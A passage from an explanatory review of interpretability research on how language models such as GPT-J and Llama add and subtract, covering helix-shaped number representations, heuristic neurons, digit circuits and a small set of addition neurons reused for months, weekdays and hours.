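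The spectrum alone would be weak evidence for the formula, because the wave of period 2 stood out in an analysis of 360 numbers but vanished in an analysis of 361. Patching gave stronger evidence. For example, if the formula's prediction for 27 replaces the vector for 61 in "61 + 45", the logit, or score, for 72 should rise. Averaged over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each method did best, inserting the real vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. The increase was 7.21 with the helix, 6.83 with the four circles without the line, 6.13 with nine principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most), and 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial.

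The helix also beat the principal components on numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Deleting the helix directions from GPT-J's vectors hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire vectors. The principal components did better on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, which suggests that the vectors contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

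### 27 + 45, circle by circle

On each circle, the position of the sum is the angle of 27 plus the angle of 45.

| Period | 27 | 45 | Sum | What it fixes | Answers still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | even | 0, 2, 4, 6 … |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17 … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 | 2, 12, 22, 32 … |
| 100 | 97.2° | 162° | 259.2° | last two digits 72 | 72, 172 |

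In exact arithmetic, the circle of period 100 would make the other circles unnecessary. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, and the cosine of 3.6° is 0.998, so a little noise could turn 72 into 71 or 73. The circles with shorter periods place neighbouring numbers further apart. On the circle of period 2, 71 and 73 are directly opposite 72. The numbers 72 and 172 have the same position on every circle, but the line could distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons that affect the scores with a period of 200, and suggested that these might separate sums below 100 from larger ones.

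If all four circles counted equally and each candidate's score were a sum of cosines, as in the Clock, 72 would score 4. The numbers 71 and 73 would score 1.12, while 62 and 82 would score 3.81 because they differ from 72 only on the largest circle. Errors of 10 should then be the most common, as they are in GPT-J, where 45.7% of wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

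A dropped carry would also make an answer 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such errors were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10. They trace the errors to the final readout, which strongly favours numbers 10 away from the answer and leans towards smaller numbers.

They also tested why a model would use circles when a line is simpler. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that accounted for 99.7% of the variation along it, added the two numbers' positions on that line, and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

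### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide GPT-J's work into four stages, counting its layers from 0 to 27:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at that operand's own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum there.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the candidate answers.

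For the second stage, they found that 20 of the 448 attention heads account for 83.9% of the effect of patching all 448. Of these 20, eleven carry the operands' helices, five late heads pass the sum's helix to the output, and four have mixed roles.

The evidence for the third and fourth stages comes from the last token and its MLPs. At some layers, the nine-value helix for *a* + *b* reproduced the last token's state better than 27 principal components did. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix fitted the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and those outputs acted mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit got worse and the MLPs acted more directly on the scores.

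The researchers then looked at individual neurons. Keeping about 1% of them, 4,587 in all, and setting the others to their average was enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. They modelled the input to each of these neurons, before its activation function, as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big[c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{Tt}\cos\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{Tt})\Big]$$

with *T* running over the four periods and the constants *c* and *d* fitted separately for each neuron. When they put these fitted values into the model in place of the real ones, it kept roughly 75% of the performance. In layers 14 to 18, the terms in *a* and *b* dominated, and in later layers the terms in *a* + *b* did.

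### Is it the Clock?

Most of this evidence concerns how GPT-J represents numbers. The model represents 27 and 45 in periodic form, depends on that form to add them, and represents the sum in the same form at the last token. Under the Clock account, the model adds by using the product formulas to get from the operands' helices to the helix of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do this, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the step.

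The helix of 72 at the last token doesn't show how the model got the answer, because a lookup table or a set of fragments could produce the same vector. The neuron fits help a little by showing that the middle MLPs receive the operands in periodic form and the later ones receive the sum. But the fitted formula has no term in *a* − *b*, the quantity that revealed the Pizza algorithm in small networks, so a good fit doesn't distinguish Pizza from Clock.

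The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker still in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Patching in the helix of an operand works well there, but patching in the helix of the sum has less effect at the last token than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, possibly because its MLPs are gated, meaning they multiply two transformations of their input. Gating is a slightly odd reason to move away from the Clock, since the Clock needs multiplication. They also say the Clock may be only one of several methods that work together. The evidence that language models represent numbers as helices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they add with the Clock algorithm.

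### Digits and number lines

Levy and Geva (2024) describe the number code differently in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, starting from models' errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit. If the model held each total as a noisy point on a number line, its errors should mostly be small.

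They trained a separate circular probe for each digit, so one probe reads the 3 in 375, another the 7 and a third the 5. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers. Mistral gives each digit its own token, so the result does not depend on whole-number tokens. Reading the whole number from one large circle worked less than 1% of the time.

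Levy and Geva tested whether Llama uses this code by reversing the vector along the two directions of one digit's probe, which should shift that digit by five and turn 375 into 325. On prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", the model gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, although about half the answers were close. They suggest that the model may hold other copies of the number that the edit misses.

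These tests do not easily distinguish the digit account from the helix. The circle for the units digit is the helix's circle of period 10. A smooth circle of period 100 would also pass the tens-digit test, because a probe could rotate it slightly so that the numbers from 20 to 29 fell nearest to the point for 2. Reversing that circle would add 50 modulo 100, which also turns 375 into 325.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that models represent numbers along a number line. They trained linear probes to read the logarithm of two- to ten-digit numbers from LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B. The readings correlated very closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. A high correlation is also easier to get over such a wide range, because the number of digits alone gives a rough estimate of the logarithm. In the first layer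 of LLaMA-2-7B, the readings depended mainly on the number of digits.

Pushing Mistral's state along the probe's direction raised its answer in up to 73% of sums, though any increase counted as a success. Another of their experiments fits a digit code better. In "5678 + 1234", replacing the state at the token 5 with the one from a prompt where that digit was 9 changed the answer from 6912 to 10912, as if the first number had become 9678. A rough linear code for size and a periodic code for digits can coexist, as in the helix.

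### Where the code comes from

Models might have developed the periodic code because it helps with addition, or it might be a by-product of how people write numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, including older word embeddings such as GloVe and several models that are not transformers. The same peaks appeared when they counted how often each number occurs in a training corpus, presumably because people write round numbers more often than nearby numbers.

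A peak at period 10 doesn't guarantee that last digits are easy to read from the vectors. Fu and colleagues prove this with an example in which each number *n* has a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T \rfloor$$

When *T* = 10, for example, 27 lies at 7*A* + 2*B*. If *B* is tiny, all numbers ending in 7 cluster near 7*A*, and a linear probe can identify them. If *B* is large, they spread along the line and mix with numbers that have other endings, and the probe does little better than chance. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on *A*.

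Trained networks can also have a strong wave of period 10 in their embeddings without a linear probe being able to read the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same ten billion tokens of web text. They scored linear probes for the last digit on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Probes on a transformer's embeddings scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger wave of period 10, but its probes scored close to 0.

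They then altered the text to find out what makes the last digit readable. When they replaced every number with a random draw that kept only the overall frequencies, the peaks remained but the score fell to chance. When they moved numbers into other documents, separating them from the words around them, the score fell to 28.8. In another version, they restricted attention so that no number could interact with any other. The transformer could not learn any sums in this setup, yet the last digit still scored 45.0.

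So text about numbers can produce a usable periodic code even when training doesn't require addition. Allowing up to eight numbers to interact raised the score to 77.2, but arithmetic may not have caused the increase, because numbers also appear together in dates, lists and prices.

Training on addition alone can also produce the code, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. In sums of up to nine digits with three digits per token, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry. Transformers trained on these sums developed almost perfectly readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10. When each number and answer fitted into one token, the remainders stayed unreadable. With one common training method, the single-token network generalized from one random start but never from another. Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums also use single tokens, so the periodic code in their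 models probably comes more from training on ordinary text than from short sums.

Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work, including Zhou and colleagues' GPT-2-XL study, for inferring modular structure from Fourier peaks. The criticism applies to peaks in embeddings, which even a frequency count can produce. It is weaker against the filtering experiments in GPT-2-XL and the patching in GPT-J, where changing the periodic part changed the answers. A model can still come to add with a code it first learned from dates and prices. Fu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained two of their transformers further on sums of six and nine digits. The transformer first trained on the original text learned markedly faster than the one first trained on randomly drawn numbers, although both began with the same peaks.

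## Neurons that each apply a simple rule

Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula describes GPT-J's neurons as sums of waves, but it doesn't explain how those neurons get from 27 and 45 to 72. Nikankin and colleagues studied the same middle and late MLPs by recording which problems make each neuron fire and which answers it then makes more likely. Most of the important neurons each seemed to apply one or a few simple numerical rules. They call such a rule a heuristic and the collection a "bag of heuristics". On their account, a model subtracts using many rules that each make some answers more likely, not a general procedure or a stored list of differences.

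The study tested four models, none with extra training on arithmetic. The problems used numbers from 0 to 300, had answers that fit into a single token, and covered all four operations. Division ignores the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
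| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The two older models look better at division than they are, because half of the division problems have the answer 0. To find the mechanism, the researchers used only the problems that a model answered correctly, which for subtraction in Pythia was one problem in 25.

### 3,200 neurons for each operation

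The Llama3-8B circuit still contained every MLP. To narrow it down, Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. In each layer from 16 on, 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness when all the others were set to their average, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. On average, two operations share only 54% of the neurons in their combined sets, so the researchers treated each operation as a separate circuit.

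There are 90,601 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 300. The circuit has 3,200 neurons, so it can't be a table with a separate neuron for each addition, although combinations of neurons could in principle store more than 3,200 entries.

### Kinds of rule

By looking at what made the neurons fire, Nikankin and colleagues identified five kinds of rule:

- **Range:** a number lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
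- **Remainder:** a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5. The divisors were 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15.
- **Digit pattern:** a number has certain digits in certain places, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- **Identical operands:** both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons favour the answer 0.
- **Several results:** the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. The researchers used this kind only for division.

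The first three kinds can apply to either operand or to the result. For example, one neuron in layer 31 fires for additions with results in the 250s, and the ten numbers most strongly associated with it are 250 to 259. A neuron in layer 29 fires for subtractions whose result is divisible by 8. Its top ten numbers, which include 192, 384 and 288, are all divisible by 16, so the label "divisible by 8" is only approximate.

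Both of these neurons are direct heuristics. Whether they fire depends on both operands, and their value vectors raise the scores of answers that fit the rule. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and its value vector often has no visible connection to the answer. One neuron in layer 16 fires when the second number in a subtraction ends in 8, but it raises the scores of 369, 271 and 761 the most. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons supply information for later layers to use.

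### How small pushes single out 158

The prompt "226 − 68 =" fits the rule of that layer-16 neuron because its second number ends in 8. In layer 24, another neuron fires because the difference is between 150 and 180. It raises the scores of all the numbers in that range, including 158. Its rule holds for 4,216 of the 45,451 subtractions that use whole numbers from 0 to 300 and don't give a negative result.

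Such broad rules can pick out one answer. As a simplified example, suppose four direct rules apply to 226 − 68, and each adds one point to every candidate answer that satisfies it.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 156 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
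| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. Without the tens-digit rule, it would tie with 168 and 178. Without the range rule, it would tie with every other number ending in 58. In the real model, the pushes differ in size and many more neurons contribute, so other rules can often break such a tie.

The example leaves out the hardest part, which is how a neuron detects that the difference lies between 150 and 180. Neither 226 nor 68 alone is enough to determine this, so the neuron's input must already reflect the difference between them, at least roughly. Checking the rule's condition therefore requires some subtraction. The label describes when the neuron fires but doesn't explain how the network produces this behavior. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits suggest one way, at least in GPT-J, since they predict a neuron's input from linear and periodic terms. The remainder rules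 may therefore be another description of Fourier features.

### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues automated the sorting of neurons into rules. To test whether a neuron follows the rule "result between 150 and 180" in subtraction, their method goes through these steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every subtraction.
2. Use the logit lens to read how strongly the neuron's value vector favours each number. Multiply each activation by the value for that problem's correct answer, which gives the neuron's push towards the right answer.
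3. Count the problems that satisfy the rule, here 4,216, and list the same number of problems on which the push is strongest.
4. Calculate what share of the listed problems satisfy the rule. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For indirect rules, the method uses the activation alone. A neuron can receive several labels, and the neuron for the 250s received three: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and a tens digit of 5. In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. The rest had patterns the researchers couldn't identify.

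The threshold of 0.6 is a judgement call. Nobody knows the true rule for any neuron, so the researchers estimated by hand how many false matches and misses each threshold would produce. At 0.6, up to two fifths of a neuron's strongest problems can break its assigned rule. The threshold is also much easier to reach for some rules than for others. Half of all subtractions start with an even number, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 0.5 on the rule "first number even". A neuron unrelated to the range 150 to 180 would score only about 0.09 on the rule for that range.

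*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) provides some independent evidence on how stable the labels are. The researchers used the same classification and threshold on three Llama models. They presented each problem in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem, and looked for neurons that were important in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, the method assigned a label to all of these neurons for multiplication and 95% for subtraction, but only 76% for addition and 55% for division. For addition, the most common labels concerned the result's digits, followed by its remainder and its range.

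On average, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons had the same set of rule types in all three formats. This measure is strict, because a single extra label counts as a mismatch. Agreement was still far above chance. For addition it was 53.9%, compared with about 5% when Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels. The labels therefore reflect real properties of the neurons, but they partly depend on how the problem is written.

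### Removing the rules

A neuron can match a rule without affecting the model's answers, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that satisfied the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the problems that satisfied the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most rules, it fell less on the other problems.

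They give two reasons why accuracy did not collapse. Some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their rule, so the model was not relying on them for those problems. Each problem also satisfies several unrelated rules, and the neurons for the other rules still favour the right answer. This is roughly what we would expect if the model combines fragments. If it looked up the complete answer to each subtraction in a table, there would be no reason for thousands of problems with results between 150 and 180 to depend on the same neurons.

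The experiment is less informative about whether the rules belong to a single procedure. Removing the neurons for one remainder from McCracken and colleagues' modular addition networks would probably reduce accuracy most on sums with that remainder, even though all the neurons in those networks follow from one formula.

In the second experiment, the researchers took a problem that the model had answered correctly and found the rules that its operands and answer satisfied. They then removed the neurons that best matched those rules, up to a fixed number. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules the problem did not satisfy. The effect appeared in all four models and was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J. This is a weak baseline, because neurons whose rules a problem does not satisfy should mostly be inactive on it.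 Still, the result means that the labels predict which neurons matter for a given problem.

To test the shared neurons, Naganna and colleagues collected problems that the model solved when they were written as code or as word problems but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They then copied the neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors, using neurons that ranked in about the top 50 of their layer in every format. For multiplication, it corrected 80% to 85%. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

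They conclude that the model uses the same neurons in every format and sometimes fails to activate them properly. This would fit with Mamidanna and colleagues' circuit, which worked on simple prompts but failed on a word problem. The formats may differ in how the numbers reach the last token, while the same neurons produce the answer. But the copied activations came from a run in which the model had already found the answer, so the repair shows that these neurons are enough to deliver an answer but doesn't show how the model works it out.

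### Why some answers are wrong

If a model answers by combining rules, it could make a mistake because too few rules cover the problem. It could also have enough rules, but some neurons might not fire or might contribute too little to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller on those problems, which fits the second.

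This is modest support, because a wrong answer means that the right one scored too low, and almost any mechanism would then show a weaker push from the neurons that produce answers. The measurement also leaves out how strongly the same neurons pushed towards the answer the model actually gave. In the simplified example, 158 could receive all four points and still score lower than 168 if a few neurons wrongly promoted 168.

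The kinds of error a model makes would be a better test. When GPT-J is wrong, it is typically off by exactly 10. Such an answer would satisfy some rules and break others, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle-based account also predicts these errors.

### Rules during training

A language model might first memorize sums and later switch to another mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues' small network did. To find out, Nikankin and colleagues examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had published from throughout its training. They used snapshots 10,000 steps apart, from step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered the model's arithmetic good, to the last one at step 143,000.

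Some of the neurons that had a rule at the end of training already had the same rule at step 23,000, and the share gradually grew from there. Earlier versions of the model also contained neurons that later lost their rule, but these mattered less. At each stage, the neurons that kept their rule until the end accounted for an average of 79% of all the rule neurons' contribution. The researchers also repeated the second ablation experiment and found that removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero in every version, even the earliest.

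Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had displaced an older mechanism, and they consider it unlikely that Pythia had a separate, algorithm-based one. But their analysis begins about a sixth of the way through training, so it can't rule out memorization before that. Pythia is also a weak place to look for an algorithm, because even its final version gets most of these additions wrong.

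### "Neither robust algorithms nor memorization"

Nikankin and colleagues summarize their findings this way, although they also describe the mechanism as lying between the two and call each neuron a memorized heuristic. They reject the idea that the model has memorized whole problems. The evidence against it is fairly good, because a few thousand neurons handle tens of thousands of problems and many of their rules are broad. But it is indirect, because the experiments didn't separate problems that had appeared in the training text from new ones.

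The case against an algorithm is weaker, even leaving aside whether a set of rules could itself count as one. It rests partly on accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's mistakes with the reliability that a real algorithm would have in theory. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the general point that a system can be competent at a task and still perform poorly because of an external constraint. A network could add correctly but give a wrong answer because its readout is noisy, which is how Kantamneni and Tegmark explain GPT-J's errors.

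The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Yan put the word "Calculate:" before sums of numbers up to 999, the same Llama model got about 99% of them right. That is slightly better than the 97% on numbers up to 300, so some of the errors on the smaller numbers may have little to do with how the model adds. High accuracy doesn't rule out rule neurons either. Llama3-70B gets 99% of subtractions right, and Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of rule neurons there.

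They acknowledge that people chose which kinds of rule to look for. A search for ranges, remainders and digit patterns will describe neurons in those terms, even if the neurons are parts of something more organized. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose such an organization, in which separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds digits. They identified the groups by how well each neuron's activity distinguished single-digit problems, such as 7 + 1 in the units place.

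To test the groups, they swapped the groups' activations between sums that involve no carrying. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying only the units group's activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the swaps gave exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. These interventions were large, since on average about 60% of a layer's MLP neurons belonged to one of the groups, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

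Baeumel and colleagues then looked at the highest-ranked neurons in each group and found familiar rules. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits, though they describe this part of their work as preliminary. The digits may organize many of the rules, but some rules fit the idea poorly. Divisibility of a three-digit result by 8 depends on all its digits, as does divisibility by 13, a rule that Nikankin and colleagues found in multiplication. The range from 150 to 180 doesn't correspond to any one digit either.

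The last limitation is that all four models in Nikankin and colleagues' study read and write these numbers as single tokens. They note that people's methods depend on splitting numbers into digits, so models that do the same might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which does split numbers into digits. After "347 + 231 =", its first pass has to produce only the 5 of 578. In the layers where it works on the answer, they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens that mostly disappeared after a few layers, and none for the units. A rule such as "the result ends in 8" would help little in that pass, so if Gemma does have a bag of heuristics, the ones it uses probably change with each digit it writes.

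## One set of addition neurons used for numbers, months and hours

"What month is six months after August?" is an addition problem modulo 12, so a language model could answer it with the Clock algorithm. It would turn halfway round a circle of months, from August to February, without doing any arithmetic on ordinary numbers. Models seem to have a suitable circle, since Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models represent the months on a circle in calendar order, and the days of the week on another circle.

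In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama3.1-8B works this way and concluded that it doesn't. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons, which the model also uses for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. Because the researchers analyzed these neurons one by one, their results also help compare the helix with the bag of heuristics.

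### The model does not turn the calendar circle

The researchers asked the model about months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with steps of up to two full cycles. When the answer fell in the same calendar year, as in "three months after June", the model was always right. When it fell in a later year, accuracy dropped to 55%. Accuracy dropped similarly for weekdays, from 95% to 65%, and for hours, from 100% to 61%. If the model were adding on a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

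At the last token, where the model forms its answer, probes also could not reliably find a circle for that answer until layers 22 to 25 of 32, counting from zero. They found the circle throughout the network at the token for the starting month or day.

By then, the model has had the answer for several layers. To locate the step that produces it, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix *R*, and replaces only the part of the state that lies along them:

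$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o)$$

Here *h*<sub>o</sub> is the state in the prompt under study and *h*<sub>c</sub> is the state in another prompt. Training adjusts *R*, but not the model, until the patch has the effect a hypothesis predicts. For example, if *R* captures the step, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce October, which is six months after April.

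In the months task, eight directions were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the starting month gave the predicted answer 93% of the time, and patching the step gave it 98% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the final answer worked 85% of the time. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into a result. The same shift occurred at layer 18 in the other tasks, including ordinary addition, although the two numbers in an ordinary sum were harder to patch separately.

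### Swapping 14 between sums and months

If the model's result for "six months after August" is really the number 14, it should be interchangeable with the result for "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between the two kinds of prompt, using directions they had trained on each task separately. The training therefore did not optimize the directions to work across tasks.

Patching the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Patching at layer 18 produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

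Patching in the opposite direction made the model complete an ordinary sum with "14". Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching their states into an ordinary sum gave different numbers. The state at layer 18 therefore still distinguishes numbers that would share a position on a circle of 12. The patch never made a month more likely as the answer to the sum. It produced the expected number in just over 60% of cases, counting as correct some answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

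The model's wrong answers are the most informative. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its state from that question into an addition problem can produce 30, the correct total. For the months questions it got wrong, 63% of interventions produced the right sum, though this figure may also include answers that were 100 too high. The model had often added correctly and then failed to find the month. A table of calendar answers that lacked the right month would not be expected to contain the number 30, but a two-step procedure can get the sum right and still fail to convert it to a month.

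Weekdays fit less neatly. The numbers lined up only when the researchers counted Monday as 5, and a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. They suspect this is because weekdays have no standard numbering, but they don't claim to understand how the model numbers them.

### How 14 becomes February

Feucht and colleagues did not study the second step, but the model's accuracy gives some indication of how that step might work. The model correctly answered all months questions with sums up to 12, 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24, and 31% of those with sums from 25 to 36. Patching larger ordinary sums into months questions led to similar errors. Llama3.1-8B is also poor at explicit questions such as "What is (20 + 10) mod 12?", even when the sums are no larger than in the calendar tasks.

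A procedure that repeatedly subtracts 12 could become less reliable with each subtraction. But the same decline would occur if the model had learned a list of pairs, such as 14 and February, and had learned them less well for numbers that people rarely use when counting months. The model may therefore calculate the sum and then look up the month, though nobody has tested this.

### Circles of 10 inside a question about 12

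To find out how the model represents 14, the researchers trained probes on ordinary addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum at the last token, for every period up to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. For longer periods, the signal was strong but spread over neighbouring periods, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because these suit a base-10 system. When they applied the same probes to the calendar questions, they also found circles with these periods. They saw no sign that the model used the natural cycles of 7, 12 and 24 to compute the sum.

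These periods also help explain why the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The two numbers have the same position on every circle, as 72 and 172 do in the helix. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never has to represent the hundreds place in calendar questions, where the sums are small.

They then changed the sum by moving its position on each circle. In "four months after March", the sum is 7, so moving it to the position for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average across many prompts in all four tasks, although the probes used to find the circles were trained only on ordinary sums.

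However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which puts the network in a state it would not normally reach. Even then, the intervention mostly failed for "three months after January" but worked well for "seven months after January". Later layers also seem to use other information, so the experiment shows that the circles can influence the answer but not that they fully determine it.

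### Finding the 28 neurons

Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron has three vectors instead of a single key and value. The gate vector *g* and the up vector *u* read the incoming state, and the down vector *d* is what the neuron writes:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h)\, d_i$$

The function σ returns roughly zero for very negative inputs and roughly the input for large positive ones. The neuron multiplies its two readings and adds *d*, scaled by their product, to the residual stream.

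Feucht and colleagues measured what share of each down vector's length lay within the directions they had found for the sum. For ordinary addition, only 28 neurons in layer 18, or about 0.2%, met a cut-off of 0.4, which the researchers chose by eye. The same cut-off gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except for one hours neuron that the researchers left out.

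They then zeroed the activations of either the 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the layer. The table covers calendar questions with steps of up to one cycle, and sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | Unchanged model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
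| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |

Both experiments left the rest of the network in place, including every attention head and the MLPs of the other 31 layers. The 86% therefore means that addition needs little from layer 18's MLP beyond the 28 neurons, not that those neurons can add on their own. Nikankin and colleagues' figure of 3,200 neurons per operation isn't comparable, because they removed neurons in every layer from 16 on.

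With only the 28 neurons, most of the additional errors came from sums of two large numbers. The cut-off had probably excluded some neurons with long periods, which help to represent a number's size.

The 28 neurons also mattered in the other phrasings the researchers tried, but they were not always sufficient. For a question about the time of a flight, the model's accuracy was 39%. It fell to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons in the layer. All of these experiments used a single model and questions that count forward. The researchers did not test questions such as "what month is four months before July?"

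### How the neurons add angles

Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically as the sum increases. They form separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron writes mainly to the circle with its own period. The directions of the groups are at right angles to one another, so a change on one circle doesn't affect the others.

On questions about hours, the gate vector of one neuron in the period-5 group responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. The neuron's up vector responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, as 6 and 11 do. The product of the two responses is large when both conditions hold. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons responded to the starting hour mainly through one vector and to the number of hours to add mainly through the other. In ordinary addition, every neuron responded to both numbers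 through both vectors, possibly because the model had already mixed the numbers before layer 18.

The Clock algorithm requires a multiplication of this kind. Suppose, as a simplification, that a neuron's gate follows one wave in *a*, its up vector follows another in *b*, and σ has no effect. With *w* = 2π/*T* for period *T*, the neuron's activation is

$$\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\psi) = \tfrac12\cos\big(w(a+b)+\phi+\psi\big) + \tfrac12\cos\big(w(a-b)+\phi-\psi\big)$$

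The first term depends on the sum, but the second depends on the difference between the numbers, which is irrelevant to the answer. A single neuron of this kind can't remove the second term, but a group of neurons with different offsets φ and ψ can, if their second terms cancel when the outputs are added. This may be one reason the model uses several neurons for a period. Feucht and colleagues do not claim that the real neurons follow this formula exactly.

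Each neuron's output is an arrow on the circle for its period. The neuron's activation scales the arrow, and a negative activation reverses it. The arrows from one group add up to a total arrow that points to the sum's position on that circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the total should point to 144° on the circle of period 5, 72° on the circle of period 10, and 36° on the circle of period 20. In the examples that Feucht and colleagues plotted, the totals pointed roughly in the right directions.

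Reversing all 28 activations reduced addition accuracy to 3%, compared with 24% when the researchers removed them. We should expect this if the outputs are arrows, because the rest of the network can still provide some information when an arrow is removed, but reversing it pushes the model towards wrong answers.

### Waves or rules?

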